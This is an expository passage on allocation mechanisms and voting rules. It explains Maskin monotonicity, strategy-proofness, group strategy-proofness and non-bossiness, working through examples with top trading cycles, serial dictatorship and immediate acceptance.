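# Maskin Monotonicity and Group Strategy-Proofness in Allocation Mechanisms

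## Allocating objects by reported rankings, and how people can manipulate

An allocation mechanism is a rule that assigns objects to people based on their reported rankings of those objects. Colleges use such rules to assign dormitory rooms, and economists have designed others for school places and for exchanges of donor kidneys, where no money changes hands. The organiser does not know the participants' true tastes, so a participant can submit a false ranking, and several can coordinate their false rankings. For a large class of mechanisms, no group can ever profit from this exactly when the outcome stays the same under certain changes in the rankings. This condition does not refer to lying or groups, but a misreport is itself a change in the rankings the mechanism receives, so limiting how the outcome responds to such changes also limits what people can achieve by misreporting, alone or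 together.

Maskin monotonicity is named after the economist Eric Maskin, who used it to study which outcomes a designer can secure as the equilibria of a game. A mechanism is Maskin monotonic if it keeps choosing the same allocation whenever rankings change without anyone's assigned object falling behind an object it used to beat. Takamiya (2000), in *Coalition Strategy-Proofness and Monotonicity in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, proved that where each person starts out owning one house, the mechanisms with this property are exactly the ones that no group can manipulate. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, give a proof that works under any restriction on which assignments are feasible. The result assumes that people care only about what they themselves receive, that their preferences are strict, and that every strict ranking is possible.

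### The model

There is a finite set of agents and a finite set of indivisible objects, with at least as many objects as agents. An allocation gives each agent exactly one object and gives no object to two agents. Each agent ranks the objects strictly and cares only about the object she receives, so she is indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same one. As Root and Ahn point out, all the conflict in such a model comes from feasibility, since an agent minds what another receives only because she can no longer have it herself.

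A list of rankings, one for each agent, is a *profile*. A mechanism $f$ assigns an allocation $f(R)$ to every profile $R$, and $f_i(R)$ is the object that agent $i$ receives. With three agents and three objects, there are six possible rankings, hence 216 profiles, and six possible allocations for each profile. A mechanism is then a table with 216 rows, and there are about $10^{168}$ ways to fill it in. Conditions such as Maskin monotonicity rule out most of these tables.

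Assuming strict rankings is partly a matter of convenience, but it also fits practice. In *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, Pycia and Ünver (2017) note that real procedures for allocating dormitory rooms, school places and hospital internships often accept only strict lists. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2024) starts from an awkward consequence of this assumption. Two agents who submit the same ranking must receive different objects, and both agree on who did better. A mechanism that does not draw lots must therefore favour one of them for reasons outside the reports.

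### Two mechanisms on one profile

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own objects a, b and c respectively. Agents 1 and 3 both want b most, so at least one of them will not get their first choice. The table gives the rankings and the outcomes of two well-known mechanisms.

| Agent | Owns | True ranking, best first | Top trading cycles | Serial dictatorship, order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, a, c | b | a |
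| 2 | b | a, b, c | a | c |
| 3 | c | b, c, a | c | b |

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published *top trading cycles* in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite object, who may be herself. There are finitely many agents and each points to someone, so following the pointing from any agent eventually leads back to an agent already visited. At least one cycle therefore exists. Cycles cannot overlap, because each agent points to only one person. Everyone in a cycle receives the object of the person she points to and leaves with it. The remaining agents then point to the owners of their favourite remaining objects, and the process repeats until no agents are left. In the example, agent 1 points to 2, agent 2 points to 1, and agent 3 points to 2. Agents 1 and 2 form a cycle and swap. Agent 3, now alone, points to herself and keeps c.

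In *serial dictatorship*, the agents choose one at a time in a fixed order, regardless of who owns what, and each takes her favourite remaining object. With the order 3, 1, 2, agent 3 takes b, agent 1 takes a, and agent 2 gets c, which she ranks last.

Agent 2 owned b and ended up with something worse. This cannot happen under top trading cycles, because an agent's own object stays available for as long as she does, but it can under some versions of serial dictatorship. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in their survey *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, describe housing lotteries at universities including Duke, Michigan and Northwestern, where a student who already has a room may keep it or give it up and enter a lottery that sets the order of choice. Some students who would like to move stay where they are because they fear getting a worse room, so beneficial trades never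 happen. The ownership in top trading cycles need not be real. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange*, studied problems in which nobody owns anything at the outset, and found that a natural class of rules that resist group manipulation works as if individuals had endowments and traded them.

### One person's lie

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no single agent can gain by misreporting. Formally, for every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every false ranking $R'_i$, agent $i$ finds $f_i(R)$ at least as good as $f_i(R'_i, R_{-i})$ according to her true ranking $R_i$, where $R_{-i}$ denotes the others' reports. Truth-telling is therefore a best reply to whatever the others report, honest or not, so an agent has no reason to guess what they will report.

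Some plausible rules fail this test. Suppose the organiser tries to satisfy as many first choices as possible. In the first round, each agent asks for her top object, and ties go to whoever comes first in the order 3, 1, 2. In the second round, the remaining agents ask for their second choices, if these are still free, and so on. (Economists call a rule of this kind the Boston mechanism, after the city's former system for assigning school places.) At the profile above, agents 1 and 3 both ask for b and agent 3 gets it, while agent 2 gets a unopposed. Agent 1 is left with c, her worst object. If she had reported a as her favourite, she would have got it, because she comes before agent 2 in the order.

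Under serial dictatorship, an agent cannot gain by misreporting her ranking, because her report does not affect which objects remain when her turn comes, and she receives the remaining object she ranked highest. Strategy-proofness is less obvious for top trading cycles, where an agent's report affects which cycles form, but Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that this mechanism has the property too. The intuition, given by Pycia and Ünver, is that until an agent leaves, the set of objects she could obtain never shrinks from one round to the next. She therefore loses nothing by holding out for her favourite.

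### Lies told together

Strategy-proofness does not rule out gains from joint misreporting. Pycia and Ünver argue that this is a practical concern, citing evidence of coordinated reporting in organ allocation and exchange. They add that joint misreporting is often the only way for a group to influence its members' assignments, since two students, for instance, cannot swap dormitory rooms afterwards without the college's approval. Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods*, argue on grounds of fairness that resistance to coalitions protects people who are less sophisticated or less well connected.

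There are two ways to make the idea precise, and they differ in what counts as a successful conspiracy. A mechanism is *group strategy-proof* if there is no profile $R$, no coalition $S$ and no set of reports $R'_S$ for its members such that

- every $i$ in $S$ finds $f_i(R'_S, R_{-S})$ at least as good as $f_i(R)$, and
- some $j$ in $S$ strictly prefers $f_j(R'_S, R_{-S})$ to $f_j(R)$.

Many authors call this the strong form, and Takamiya calls it coalition strategy-proofness. A mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport so that every member strictly gains. The strong form is more demanding because it also rules out misreports in which some members gain and the others neither gain nor lose. Both forms imply strategy-proofness, because a coalition may have a single member.

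The definition of the strong form does not require every member of $S$ to lie, since $R'_S$ may contain the true rankings of some of them. Suppose that one agent can change her report, keep an object as good as before, and thereby improve what another agent gets. Even if the other agent reports truthfully, the two form a coalition in which nobody loses and one member gains, so the mechanism is not group strategy-proof.

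Takamiya describes a mechanism that shows the difference between the two forms. It uses only agent 1's ranking. She gets her first choice, and her lower choices go to the other agents in a fixed order, here agent 3 and then agent 2. At the profile in the table, agent 1 gets b, agent 3 gets a and agent 2 gets c, so agents 2 and 3 each get their worst object. If agent 1 instead reports the ranking b, c, a, she still gets b, but agent 3 now gets c and agent 2 gets a, and both are better off. Agents 1 and 2 can therefore manipulate the mechanism in the strong sense, even though agent 2 reports truthfully. The mechanism still satisfies the weak form, because no coalition can change the allocation without agent 1, and she can never strictly gain when she already gets her favourite object.

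The strong form is reasonable even though agent 1 gains nothing from her lie, because she loses nothing either, and friendship or a small favour would be enough to persuade her. The equivalence with Maskin monotonicity holds for the strong form, which is also the one that forbids agents to be "bossy", meaning to change what others receive while keeping their own assignment.

### How top trading cycles withstands a coalition

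At the profile in the table, only agent 3 has anything to gain under top trading cycles, and she wants b. She can get it only in a cycle in which she points to agent 2. Either agent 2 points back at her and receives c, or agent 2 points to agent 1, who points to agent 3 and receives c. In both cases, the agent who receives c must lie to help agent 3 and gets their worst object instead of their best, so no coalition succeeds.

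Charles Bird published a proof of the general result, that top trading cycles is group strategy-proof, in 1984. Forty years later, Sandholtz and Tai showed that its key lemma was false as stated. Bird had claimed that an agent can do better only if someone who leaves in an earlier cycle falsely promotes an object from a later one. Their counterexample has four agents. Agent 1 wants agent 2's house, agent 2 wants agent 3's, and agent 3 wants agent 1's, so the three trade in a cycle. Agent 4 also wants agent 3's house but has to keep her own. If agent 2 pretends to like agent 1's house best, agents 1 and 2 swap. Agent 3's favourite is then gone, so she turns to her next choice, agent 4's house, and trades with agent 4. Agent 4 gains, even though the only house falsely promoted was in the original cycle. Under the corrected lemma, an agent can do better only if someone in an earlier cycle falsely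 promotes an object from *her own cycle or a later one*.

That is enough for the weak form. Consider the coalition member who would leave earliest if everyone told the truth. She can gain only if someone who leaves in an earlier cycle misreports, but no coalition member leaves earlier than she does, so she does not gain.

Proving the strong form takes one more step. Sandholtz and Tai prove that the outcome of a joint lie stays the same if each member instead reports her true ranking with the object she receives under the lie moved to the top. If some member gains, then by the corrected lemma, someone in an earlier cycle has promoted an object from her own cycle or a later one above her truthful assignment. She must belong to the coalition, and the only object she has promoted is the one she now receives. Under truthful reports that object was still available when her turn came and she took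 another, so she truly prefers the one she took. Someone in the coalition is therefore worse off, as agent 2 was in the example, where she gave up agent 3's house for one that she ranks below her own.

### Efficiency

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off, and a mechanism is Pareto efficient if it picks a Pareto efficient allocation at every profile. In the example, leaving everyone with her own object would be inefficient, because agents 1 and 2 would both prefer to swap. Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship are both Pareto efficient, but they favour different people. Sönmez and Ünver report that every Pareto efficient allocation results from a serial dictatorship in some order. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the same allocation as top trading cycles.

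A group strategy-proof mechanism need not be efficient. For example, a mechanism that returns the allocation (a, b, c) whatever the agents report is group strategy-proof, since no lie has any effect, but it is often wasteful. Root and Ahn observe that such waste can occur only when the mechanism never produces the better allocations. Suppose that at some profile everyone weakly prefers, and someone strictly prefers, an allocation that the mechanism returns at another profile. Then all the agents together could report that other profile and obtain it, so the mechanism would not be group strategy-proof. It follows, as Takamiya also proved for housing markets, that a group strategy-proof mechanism is Pareto efficient if every allocation is the outcome of at least one profile.

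## What Maskin monotonicity requires

A Maskin monotonic mechanism keeps its choice when preferences change, as long as that choice does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. This condition is easiest to define exactly in voting, where everyone gets the same outcome.

### Voting

A voting rule $f$ picks one alternative from a finite set $A$ for every profile of the voters' strict rankings. The *lower contour set* of an alternative $x$, for a voter with ranking $R_i$, contains every alternative that she finds no better than $x$:

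$$L(x, R_i) = \{\, y \in A : x \mathrel{R_i} y \,\}$$

Here $x \mathrel{R_i} y$ means that she finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, so the set always includes $x$ itself. A new ranking $R'_i$ is a *monotonic transformation* of $R_i$ at $x$ if $L(x, R_i) \subseteq L(x, R'_i)$. In words, no alternative that $x$ was at least as good as may overtake it. Alternatives that ranked above $x$ may fall below it, and alternatives on the same side of $x$ may change places.

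The rule $f$ is *Maskin monotonic* if, for all profiles $R$ and $R'$,

$$f(R) = x \ \text{ and } \ L(x, R_i) \subseteq L(x, R'_i) \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(R') = x.$$

If $x$ falls behind a single alternative in a single voter's ranking, the rule is free to choose something else.

Maskin (2007) gives an example in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, of an authority that must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants a source that both rank first or second. When the two care mostly about the present, Alice ranks gas, oil, coal, nuclear and Bob ranks nuclear, oil, coal, gas, so the authority wants oil. When they care more about the future, Alice ranks nuclear, gas, coal, oil and Bob ranks oil, gas, coal, nuclear, so it wants gas. This rule is Maskin monotonic. When the consumers start to care more about the future, oil's lower contour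 set for Alice shrinks from oil, coal and nuclear to oil alone, so the authority may abandon oil. In the other direction, gas falls from second to last in Bob's ranking, so the authority may abandon gas.

Maskin then changes the example so that Bob's ranking stays the same and Alice's only change is to move nuclear above coal at the bottom of her list. The authority wants oil before this change and nuclear after it. Both consumers still rank oil above everything they ranked it above before, so the rule is not Maskin monotonic. Someone might still defend the switch, since nuclear is Bob's favourite and Alice now minds it less.

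Maskin identified the condition in the mid-1970s while studying which rules a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium. He circulated the result as a working paper in 1977 and published it only in 1999, as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*. He called the property monotonicity, and other economists later added his name. Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, studied essentially the same property of voting rules and called it strong positive association, so the older literature uses both terms. Maskin's version is slightly more general. In the statement given in *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002), a rule may declare several outcomes optimal at once, and an optimal outcome must remain optimal if it does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. For a rule that always returns one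 outcome, this is equivalent to the definition above.

### Assigning private objects

In an allocation problem, the outcome is a whole allocation, but each agent ranks only the objects. Klaus and Bochet (2013), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, cover both elections and allocation problems with one model, in which an outcome is a list with one entry for each agent. In an election, all entries must be the same, because everybody gets the same winner. When agents divide up indivisible objects, all entries must differ. In both cases, an agent's preferences over lists depend only on her own entry.

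The definition therefore carries over, and it becomes easier to use. Agent $i$'s lower contour set at an allocation $x$ contains every allocation that gives her an object no better than $x_i$. Take agent 3 from the earlier example, who ranks b, c, a and receives c under top trading cycles. Of the six possible allocations, four give her c or a, and these make up her lower contour set. It is enough to list the objects c and a. Written with objects, a mechanism is Maskin monotonic if

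$$f(R) = x \ \text{ and } \ L(x_i, R_i) \subseteq L(x_i, R'_i) \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(R') = x.$$

The "if" part concerns each agent's own object separately, but the conclusion is that the whole allocation stays the same, including the assignments of agents whose rankings did not change.

Maskin monotonicity is more restrictive when agents receive objects they rank low. If an agent receives her first choice, only rankings that keep that object at the top are monotonic transformations for her. If she receives her last choice, her lower contour set contains only that object, so every ranking is a monotonic transformation and the allocation must stay the same whatever she reports.

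### One agent at a time

To test a mechanism against the definition, one would seem to have to consider every way in which several rankings can change together. Takamiya points out that single changes are enough, because there are finitely many agents. Suppose that the mechanism chooses $x$ at $R$, and that $R'$ is a monotonic transformation of $R$ at $x$ for everyone. Replace the rankings in turn:

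$$(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n) \to (R'_1, R_2, \dots, R_n) \to (R'_1, R'_2, \dots, R_n) \to \dots \to (R'_1, R'_2, \dots, R'_n)$$

If agents change their rankings one at a time and each change leaves $x$ in place, agent $i$ still holds $x_i$ when her turn comes. Her change is therefore a monotonic transformation at the object she holds, and after $n$ steps the mechanism still chooses $x$. The converse holds because an unchanged ranking is trivially a monotonic transformation.

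The argument works only if every step preserves the whole allocation. *Individual monotonicity*, which Klaus and Bochet call unilateral monotonicity and credit to Takamiya, is weaker because it requires only that the agent whose ranking changes keep her own object. It is equivalent to Maskin monotonicity in an election, where everyone has the same outcome, but not in an allocation problem. For example, Takamiya describes a mechanism that uses only agent 1's ranking. When she reverses her two lower choices, she keeps object b, as individual monotonicity requires, but the other two agents' objects change, so the mechanism is not Maskin monotonic.

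The steps can be smaller still, because any monotonic transformation breaks down into swaps of two neighbouring objects in one agent's ranking, each of them also a monotonic transformation. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025), a paper on mechanisms that draw lots, uses this fact. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that the old and new rankings order differently turns the old ranking into the new one. The agent's own object never moves down in the process, because nothing that was below it in the old ranking is above it in the new one. With three agents and three objects, there are 216 profiles, three agents who might change and two neighbouring pairs in each ranking, which makes at most 1,296 cases to check. Applying the definition directly would mean checking 46,440 ordered pairs of profiles.

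### Top trading cycles passes

At the profile in the earlier example, top trading cycles gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3. The table lists the rankings that count as monotonic transformations there, including the original ones.

| Agent | Ranking | Receives | Lower contour set | Monotonic transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | b | a, b, c | b, a, c; b, c, a |
| 2 | a, b, c | a | a, b, c | a, b, c; a, c, b |
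| 3 | b, c, a | c | a, c | b, c, a; c, b, a; c, a, b |

If agent 3 moves c to the top of her list, she points to herself from the start instead of to agent 2, and she keeps c. Agents 1 and 2 swap as before. If agent 1 then exchanges a and c, the two objects below b, she still points to agent 2, who still points back, so the allocation stays the same. The table allows $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ profiles. Agents 1 and 2 rank each other's objects first in all of them, so the outcome never changes.

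Now suppose that agent 1 moves c above b and reports c, b, a. This is not a monotonic transformation, because c used to rank below b. Agent 1 points to agent 3, agent 3 to agent 2 and agent 2 to agent 1, so all three trade in one cycle. Agent 1 gets c, agent 2 still gets a, and agent 3 gets b. This does not violate Maskin monotonicity, which applies only to monotonic transformations. A non-monotonic transformation can also leave the allocation unchanged. If agent 3 instead moves a above c, her assigned object falls in her ranking, but agents 1 and 2 still trade with each other and she still gets c.

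*Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (2025) describes the general result, that top trading cycles is Maskin monotonic when preferences are strict, as straightforward to prove. Suppose the procedure gives allocation $x$ at $R$, and everyone's ranking then undergoes a monotonic transformation at her object. The agents who left in the first round received their favourites among all the objects. Those objects are still their favourites, so the agents point to each other again and the same cycles form. An agent who left in a later round received the best object still available, so everything she preferred had already gone. Any object above hers in the new ranking was also above it in the old one. Once the earlier cycles have left, she therefore points to the same object again, and her cycle forms as it did at $R$. Some cycles may form sooner than before, as agent 3's did, but this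 makes no difference because a cycle stays in place until its members leave.

Takamiya reaches the same conclusion from Bird's theorem that no coalition can manipulate top trading cycles. The direct argument does not use Bird's theorem, so combining it with the equivalence between Maskin monotonicity and group strategy-proofness gives a second proof of that theorem.

### Immediate acceptance fails

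The Boston mechanism is now usually called *immediate acceptance*. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2024) recalls that he and a colleague named it after Boston because they concluded that the city was probably the first to adopt it. The newer name distinguishes the mechanism, in which admissions are final, from David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's deferred acceptance, in which schools can replace students they have provisionally admitted. In the definition of immediate acceptance in *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023), each school admits applicants by its own order of priority, whereas the earlier example used one order for every object.

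Suppose schools a, b and c have one seat each. School a gives student 1 priority over student 2, and school b gives student 2 priority over student 3.

| Student | True ranking | Outcome if all are honest | Outcome if student 2 reports b, a, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a | a |
| 2 | a, b, c | c | b |
| 3 | b, c, a | b | c |

When everyone is honest, students 1 and 2 both apply to a, which admits student 1. Student 3 is the only applicant to b and gets in. Student 2 applies to b in the second step, but its seat is already taken, so she ends up at c even though she has priority over student 3 at b.

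Student 2 ranks c last, so every ranking is a monotonic transformation for her at c, including b, a, c. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires the allocation to stay the same when she reports that ranking. Under immediate acceptance it changes, because she applies to b in the first step and beats student 3 for the seat, leaving student 3 with c. Student 2 truly prefers b to c, so the misreport that reveals the violation of Maskin monotonicity also gets her a school she prefers.

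With three students and three schools of one seat each, immediate acceptance violates Maskin monotonicity at some preference profile, whatever the strict priorities. We can label the students so that student 1 has the highest priority at a and student 2 has higher priority than student 3 at b. Suppose student 1 ranks a first, student 2 ranks a, b, c, and student 3 ranks b first. Student 2 is then rejected at a, finds b taken and gets c, but she would get b if she ranked it first.

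Immediate acceptance fails Maskin monotonicity because, by design, a student's chances depend on the position in which she ranks a school. Whether student 2 gets b depends on whether she ranks it first or second, even though she prefers it to c in both cases, and Maskin monotonicity depends only on how her other options compare with c. Chen (2011), in *Characterizing the Boston Mechanism*, bases his analysis on respect of preference rankings, which requires that if a student prefers a school to her own, all its seats went to students who ranked it at least as high as she did. He proves that immediate acceptance is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition and also settles ties between equal ranks by priority. Kojima and Ünver (2014), in *The "Boston" School-Choice Mechanism*, use a weakened form of Maskin monotonicity that immediate acceptance does satisfy. It is called rank-respecting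 invariance in the published paper and rank-respecting Maskin monotonicity in the earlier version that Chen knew.

Immediate acceptance is Pareto efficient with respect to the rankings that students report, so efficiency does not imply Maskin monotonicity. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that students can manipulate the mechanism both in theory and in the field. Chen cites a result by Parag Pathak and Sönmez that the mechanism favours sophisticated students over sincere ones. Student 3 is a sincere student who reports her true ranking both times and loses her first choice because student 2 reports strategically.

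### Conditions with similar names

Voting theorists use the word monotonicity for a much weaker condition. According to *Monotonicity and IRV*, by the American electoral reform group FairVote, a winning candidate should not lose because some voters raise her on their ballots while leaving the order of the other candidates unchanged. Raising the winner in this way is always a monotonic transformation, so every Maskin monotonic voting rule meets the criterion. Some voting rules meet the criterion without being Maskin monotonic, because Maskin monotonicity also applies when voters reorder the other candidates.

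Plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places, meets the voting criterion but is not Maskin monotonic. Suppose that three voters rank x, y, z, two rank y, z, x and two rank z, y, x. Candidate x wins with three first places. If the last two voters now put y ahead of z, x has not fallen relative to any other candidate in any voter's ranking, yet y wins by four votes to three. Plurality still meets the voting criterion because raising the winner in a voter's ranking never reduces the winner's first places or increases another candidate's.

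Some voting methods fail even the weaker criterion. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each. Suppose 39 voters rank x, y, z in that order, 35 rank y, z, x, and 26 rank z, x, y. Candidate z is eliminated first, and x beats y by 65 to 35. If ten of the voters who ranked y first move x to the top, x has 49 first places, y has 25 and z has 26. Now y is eliminated, those 25 ballots go to z, and x loses to z by 49 to 51 despite having gained support. Keskin and colleagues (2022) observe that under such a rule, a candidate is unsure whether to try to win over more voters. They also warn against confusing the criterion with the stronger conditions of implementation theory.

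The monotonicity of auction theory concerns amounts of money. Suppose that a bidder's reported values change, and that the outcome for her changes from $x$ to $y$ as a result, while all other reports stay the same. If $v$ gives her old values and $v'$ her new ones, the condition, usually called weak monotonicity, requires

$$v'(y) - v'(x) \ \ge\ v(y) - v(x).$$

Her value for $y$ relative to $x$ must not have fallen. In a single-item auction, this means that a bidder who wins with one bid also wins with any higher bid.

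Weak monotonicity allows changes that Maskin monotonicity forbids. Consider a rule that assigns two objects so as to maximise the sum of the agents' values. Agent 1 values a at 10 and b at 7, and agent 2 values a at 10 and b at 8. The rule gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, for a total of 18 instead of 17. If agent 1's value for b rises to 9, the rule swaps the objects, for a total of 19. Agent 1's relative value for b has risen from −3 to −1, so the change satisfies weak monotonicity. But she still prefers a to b, so nobody's ranking has changed, and the rule is not Maskin monotonic. Maskin and Sjöström note that a Maskin monotonic rule can depend only on how people order the outcomes, whereas this rule depends on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. A designer who can charge payments can make the rule strategy-proof, because agent 2 can pay for taking a, but the allocation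 problems here don't involve money.

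## Why strategy-proofness alone is enough in voting but not in allocation

If voters may hold any strict ranking, a voting rule that no single voter can manipulate cannot be manipulated by a group either. This is not always true of allocation mechanisms, because an agent may be able to change what others receive without changing her own object. A voter cannot do this, since everyone in an election gets the same winner.

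### One voter at a time

Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that when every strict ranking is possible, a voting rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. They prove both directions by changing the report of a single voter $i$ while the others keep theirs.

Suppose that the rule $f$ is strategy-proof and chooses $x$ at the profile $R$. Voter $i$ replaces her ranking $R_i$ with $R'_i$, a monotonic transformation at $x$, and the rule now chooses some other alternative $y$. Rankings are strict, so there are two cases:

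- She ranks $y$ above $x$ in $R_i$. A voter whose true ranking is $R_i$ can then gain by reporting $R'_i$.
- She ranks $x$ above $y$ in $R_i$. Then $x$ is also above $y$ in $R'_i$, because nothing that $x$ used to beat has overtaken it. A voter whose true ranking is $R'_i$ gets $y$ if she is honest, and she can get $x$, which she prefers, by reporting $R_i$.

Strategy-proofness excludes both cases, so the rule must still choose $x$. The other voters can then change their rankings in the same way, one at a time, and the outcome remains $x$. The rule is therefore Maskin monotonic.

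In Maskin's example, an energy authority switches from oil to nuclear when Alice moves nuclear above coal, which violates monotonicity. Alice still prefers oil to nuclear, so she gains by lying and reporting her old ranking.

For the converse, suppose that the rule is Maskin monotonic but that voter $i$ can gain by lying. She gets $x$ if she reports her true ranking $R_i$ and $y$ if she reports $R'_i$, and she truly prefers $y$ to $x$. Now consider a third ranking $R^*_i$, with the outcome she gains by lying in first place and the truthful outcome in second:

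$$R^*_i:\quad y,\ x,\ \text{then everything else in any order.}$$

The ranking $R^*_i$ puts $y$ first and $x$ second. Since she truly prefers $y$ to $x$, $R^*_i$ is a monotonic transformation of her true ranking $R_i$ at $x$, so the rule must choose $x$ when she reports $R^*_i$. Since $y$ is first in $R^*_i$, $R^*_i$ is also a monotonic transformation of her lie $R'_i$ at $y$, so the rule must choose $y$. The rule cannot choose both, so she has no profitable lie.

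Plurality voting, which is not Maskin monotonic, illustrates the construction. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z, two rank y, z, x, and one ranks z, y, x, with ties going to the alphabetically earlier candidate. Candidates x and y have two first places each, so x wins. The fifth voter prefers y to x and can make y win by reporting y, z, x. Her constructed ranking is y, x, z. If she reports it, Maskin monotonicity requires x to win, because x has not fallen relative to any other candidate compared with her honest ballot, but under plurality y wins.

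### Groups of voters

In an election, the strong and weak forms of group strategy-proofness are equivalent. If a coalition changes the winner, each member strictly prefers either the old winner or the new one, so any member who is not worse off must be better off. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979) proved in *The strategy-proof social choice functions* that strategy-proofness implies both forms.

When a rule has only two attainable outcomes, $x$ and $y$, strategy-proofness prevents a coalition from lying jointly in a way that benefits every member. Suppose that every member prefers $y$ to $x$, that honesty gives $x$ and that their joint lie gives $y$. Let the members switch to their false reports one at a time. At some step the outcome changes from $x$ to $y$, and the member who switches at that step gains by lying, given what the others are reporting at that point. This contradicts strategy-proofness.

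With a third outcome, the coalition might move from $x$ to $y$ through $z$. Suppose that voter 1 ranks $y, x, z$ and voter 2 ranks $z, y, x$. Voter 1's lie changes the outcome from $x$ to $z$, which she likes less, and voter 2's lie then changes it from $z$ to $y$, which voter 2 likes less. Neither lie is profitable by itself, but both voters prefer $y$ to $x$. Maskin monotonicity rules this out because it covers simultaneous changes by any number of voters, so the construction still works when all the members rank $y$ first and $x$ second at the same time.

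Strategy-proofness also implies group strategy-proofness in some other settings where people's preferences have a known structure. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions on the domain of preferences under which this holds for every rule.

### Three outcomes leave only dictators

Few voting rules are strategy-proof, so the equivalence means that few are Maskin monotonic. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategy-proof rule with at least three attainable outcomes is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets her favourite attainable outcome. Klaus and Bochet point out that few rules other than dictatorships are therefore Maskin monotonic when all strict rankings are possible.

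Root and Ahn treat voting as an allocation problem in which all agents must receive the same object, and their method gives a short proof for two voters. Suppose a, b and c are all attainable. Because the rule is group strategy-proof, it is Pareto efficient, so it never picks an alternative when both voters prefer another attainable one.

Let voter 1 rank a first and b second, and let voter 2 rank b first and a second. Both prefer a and b to every other alternative, so the winner must be a or b. Suppose a wins. If voter 2 changes her ranking but keeps b on top, b cannot become the winner, because she could then have gained by reporting the new ranking when the old one was true. A third alternative cannot win either, because both voters prefer b to it. So a still wins. It also still wins if voter 1 reorders the alternatives below a, since otherwise she would gain by reporting her old ranking.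 Therefore a wins whenever voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks b first.

Write (a, b) for this conflict, with voter 1's wish first. Voter 1 must also prevail in (a, c). Otherwise voter 2 would prevail there, and with the true ranking b, c, a she could get c instead of a by pretending to want c most. Voter 1 must prevail in (c, b) too, since otherwise, with the true ranking c, a, b, she could get a instead of b by pretending to want a most. In general, two conflicts that share one voter's wish have the same winner. With three alternatives, a chain of shared wishes runs through all six conflicts:

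$$(a,b),\ (a,c),\ (b,c),\ (b,a),\ (c,a),\ (c,b)$$

Voter 1 therefore wins every conflict and is a dictator. With only two alternatives, neither voter wants the same alternative in both (a, b) and (b, a), so voter 1 can win one conflict and voter 2 the other. If voter 1 wins (a, b) and voter 2 wins (b, a), the outcome is a both times. The rule then elects b only if both voters want it, so each can veto b. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) uses a single proof to derive both Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining individual rankings into a collective one.

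Allocating private objects allows more kinds of mechanism than voting does. Two agents who cannot share an object conflict only when both want the same one. In the conflict (a, a) both want a, and in (b, b) both want b, so neither agent wants the same object in both conflicts. Root and Ahn observe that a mechanism can therefore let one agent win a and the other win b, as if each owned one of the objects.

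### Where the proof stops

One can think of an allocation problem as an election whose candidates are whole allocations. With three agents and three objects, there are six candidates, which voters could rank strictly in 720 ways. But an agent who cares only about her own object has just six possible rankings, and she is always indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same object. The theorem on voting does not apply because it assumes that all 720 strict rankings are possible.

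Half of the voting proof also works for allocation, and it shows that every Maskin monotonic allocation mechanism is strategy-proof. If an agent gains by lying, she must receive a different object from the one she gets by telling the truth. She can therefore still rank the object she gains first and the one she gets by telling the truth second, and Maskin monotonicity then leads to the same contradiction as before.

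The half that starts from strategy-proofness breaks down, because there is now a third case. Agent $i$'s change of report may turn the allocation $x$ into a different allocation $y$ that gives her the same object, $x_i = y_i$. She neither gains nor loses, so strategy-proofness does not exclude the change. The argument shows only that her own object stays the same, which is individual monotonicity:

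$$f(R) = x \ \text{ and } \ L(x_i, R_i) \subseteq L(x_i, R'_i) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = x_i.$$

Takamiya proves that individual monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness. If individual monotonicity held but agent $i$ could gain by lying, then under the constructed ranking the mechanism would have to give her both her truthful object and the one she gains by lying, which is impossible because no agent receives two objects. This contradiction involves only agent $i$'s assignment, so the proof does not depend on what the other agents receive.

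When several agents change their rankings one at a time, agent 1's change may give agent 2 a different object. Agent 2's new ranking is a monotonic transformation at her old object, but it may not be one at the object she now holds.

### Non-bossiness

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, introduced the condition that fills this gap. A mechanism is non-bossy if an agent who keeps her own assignment after a change of report also leaves everyone else's unchanged:

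$$f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f_i(R) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f(R).$$

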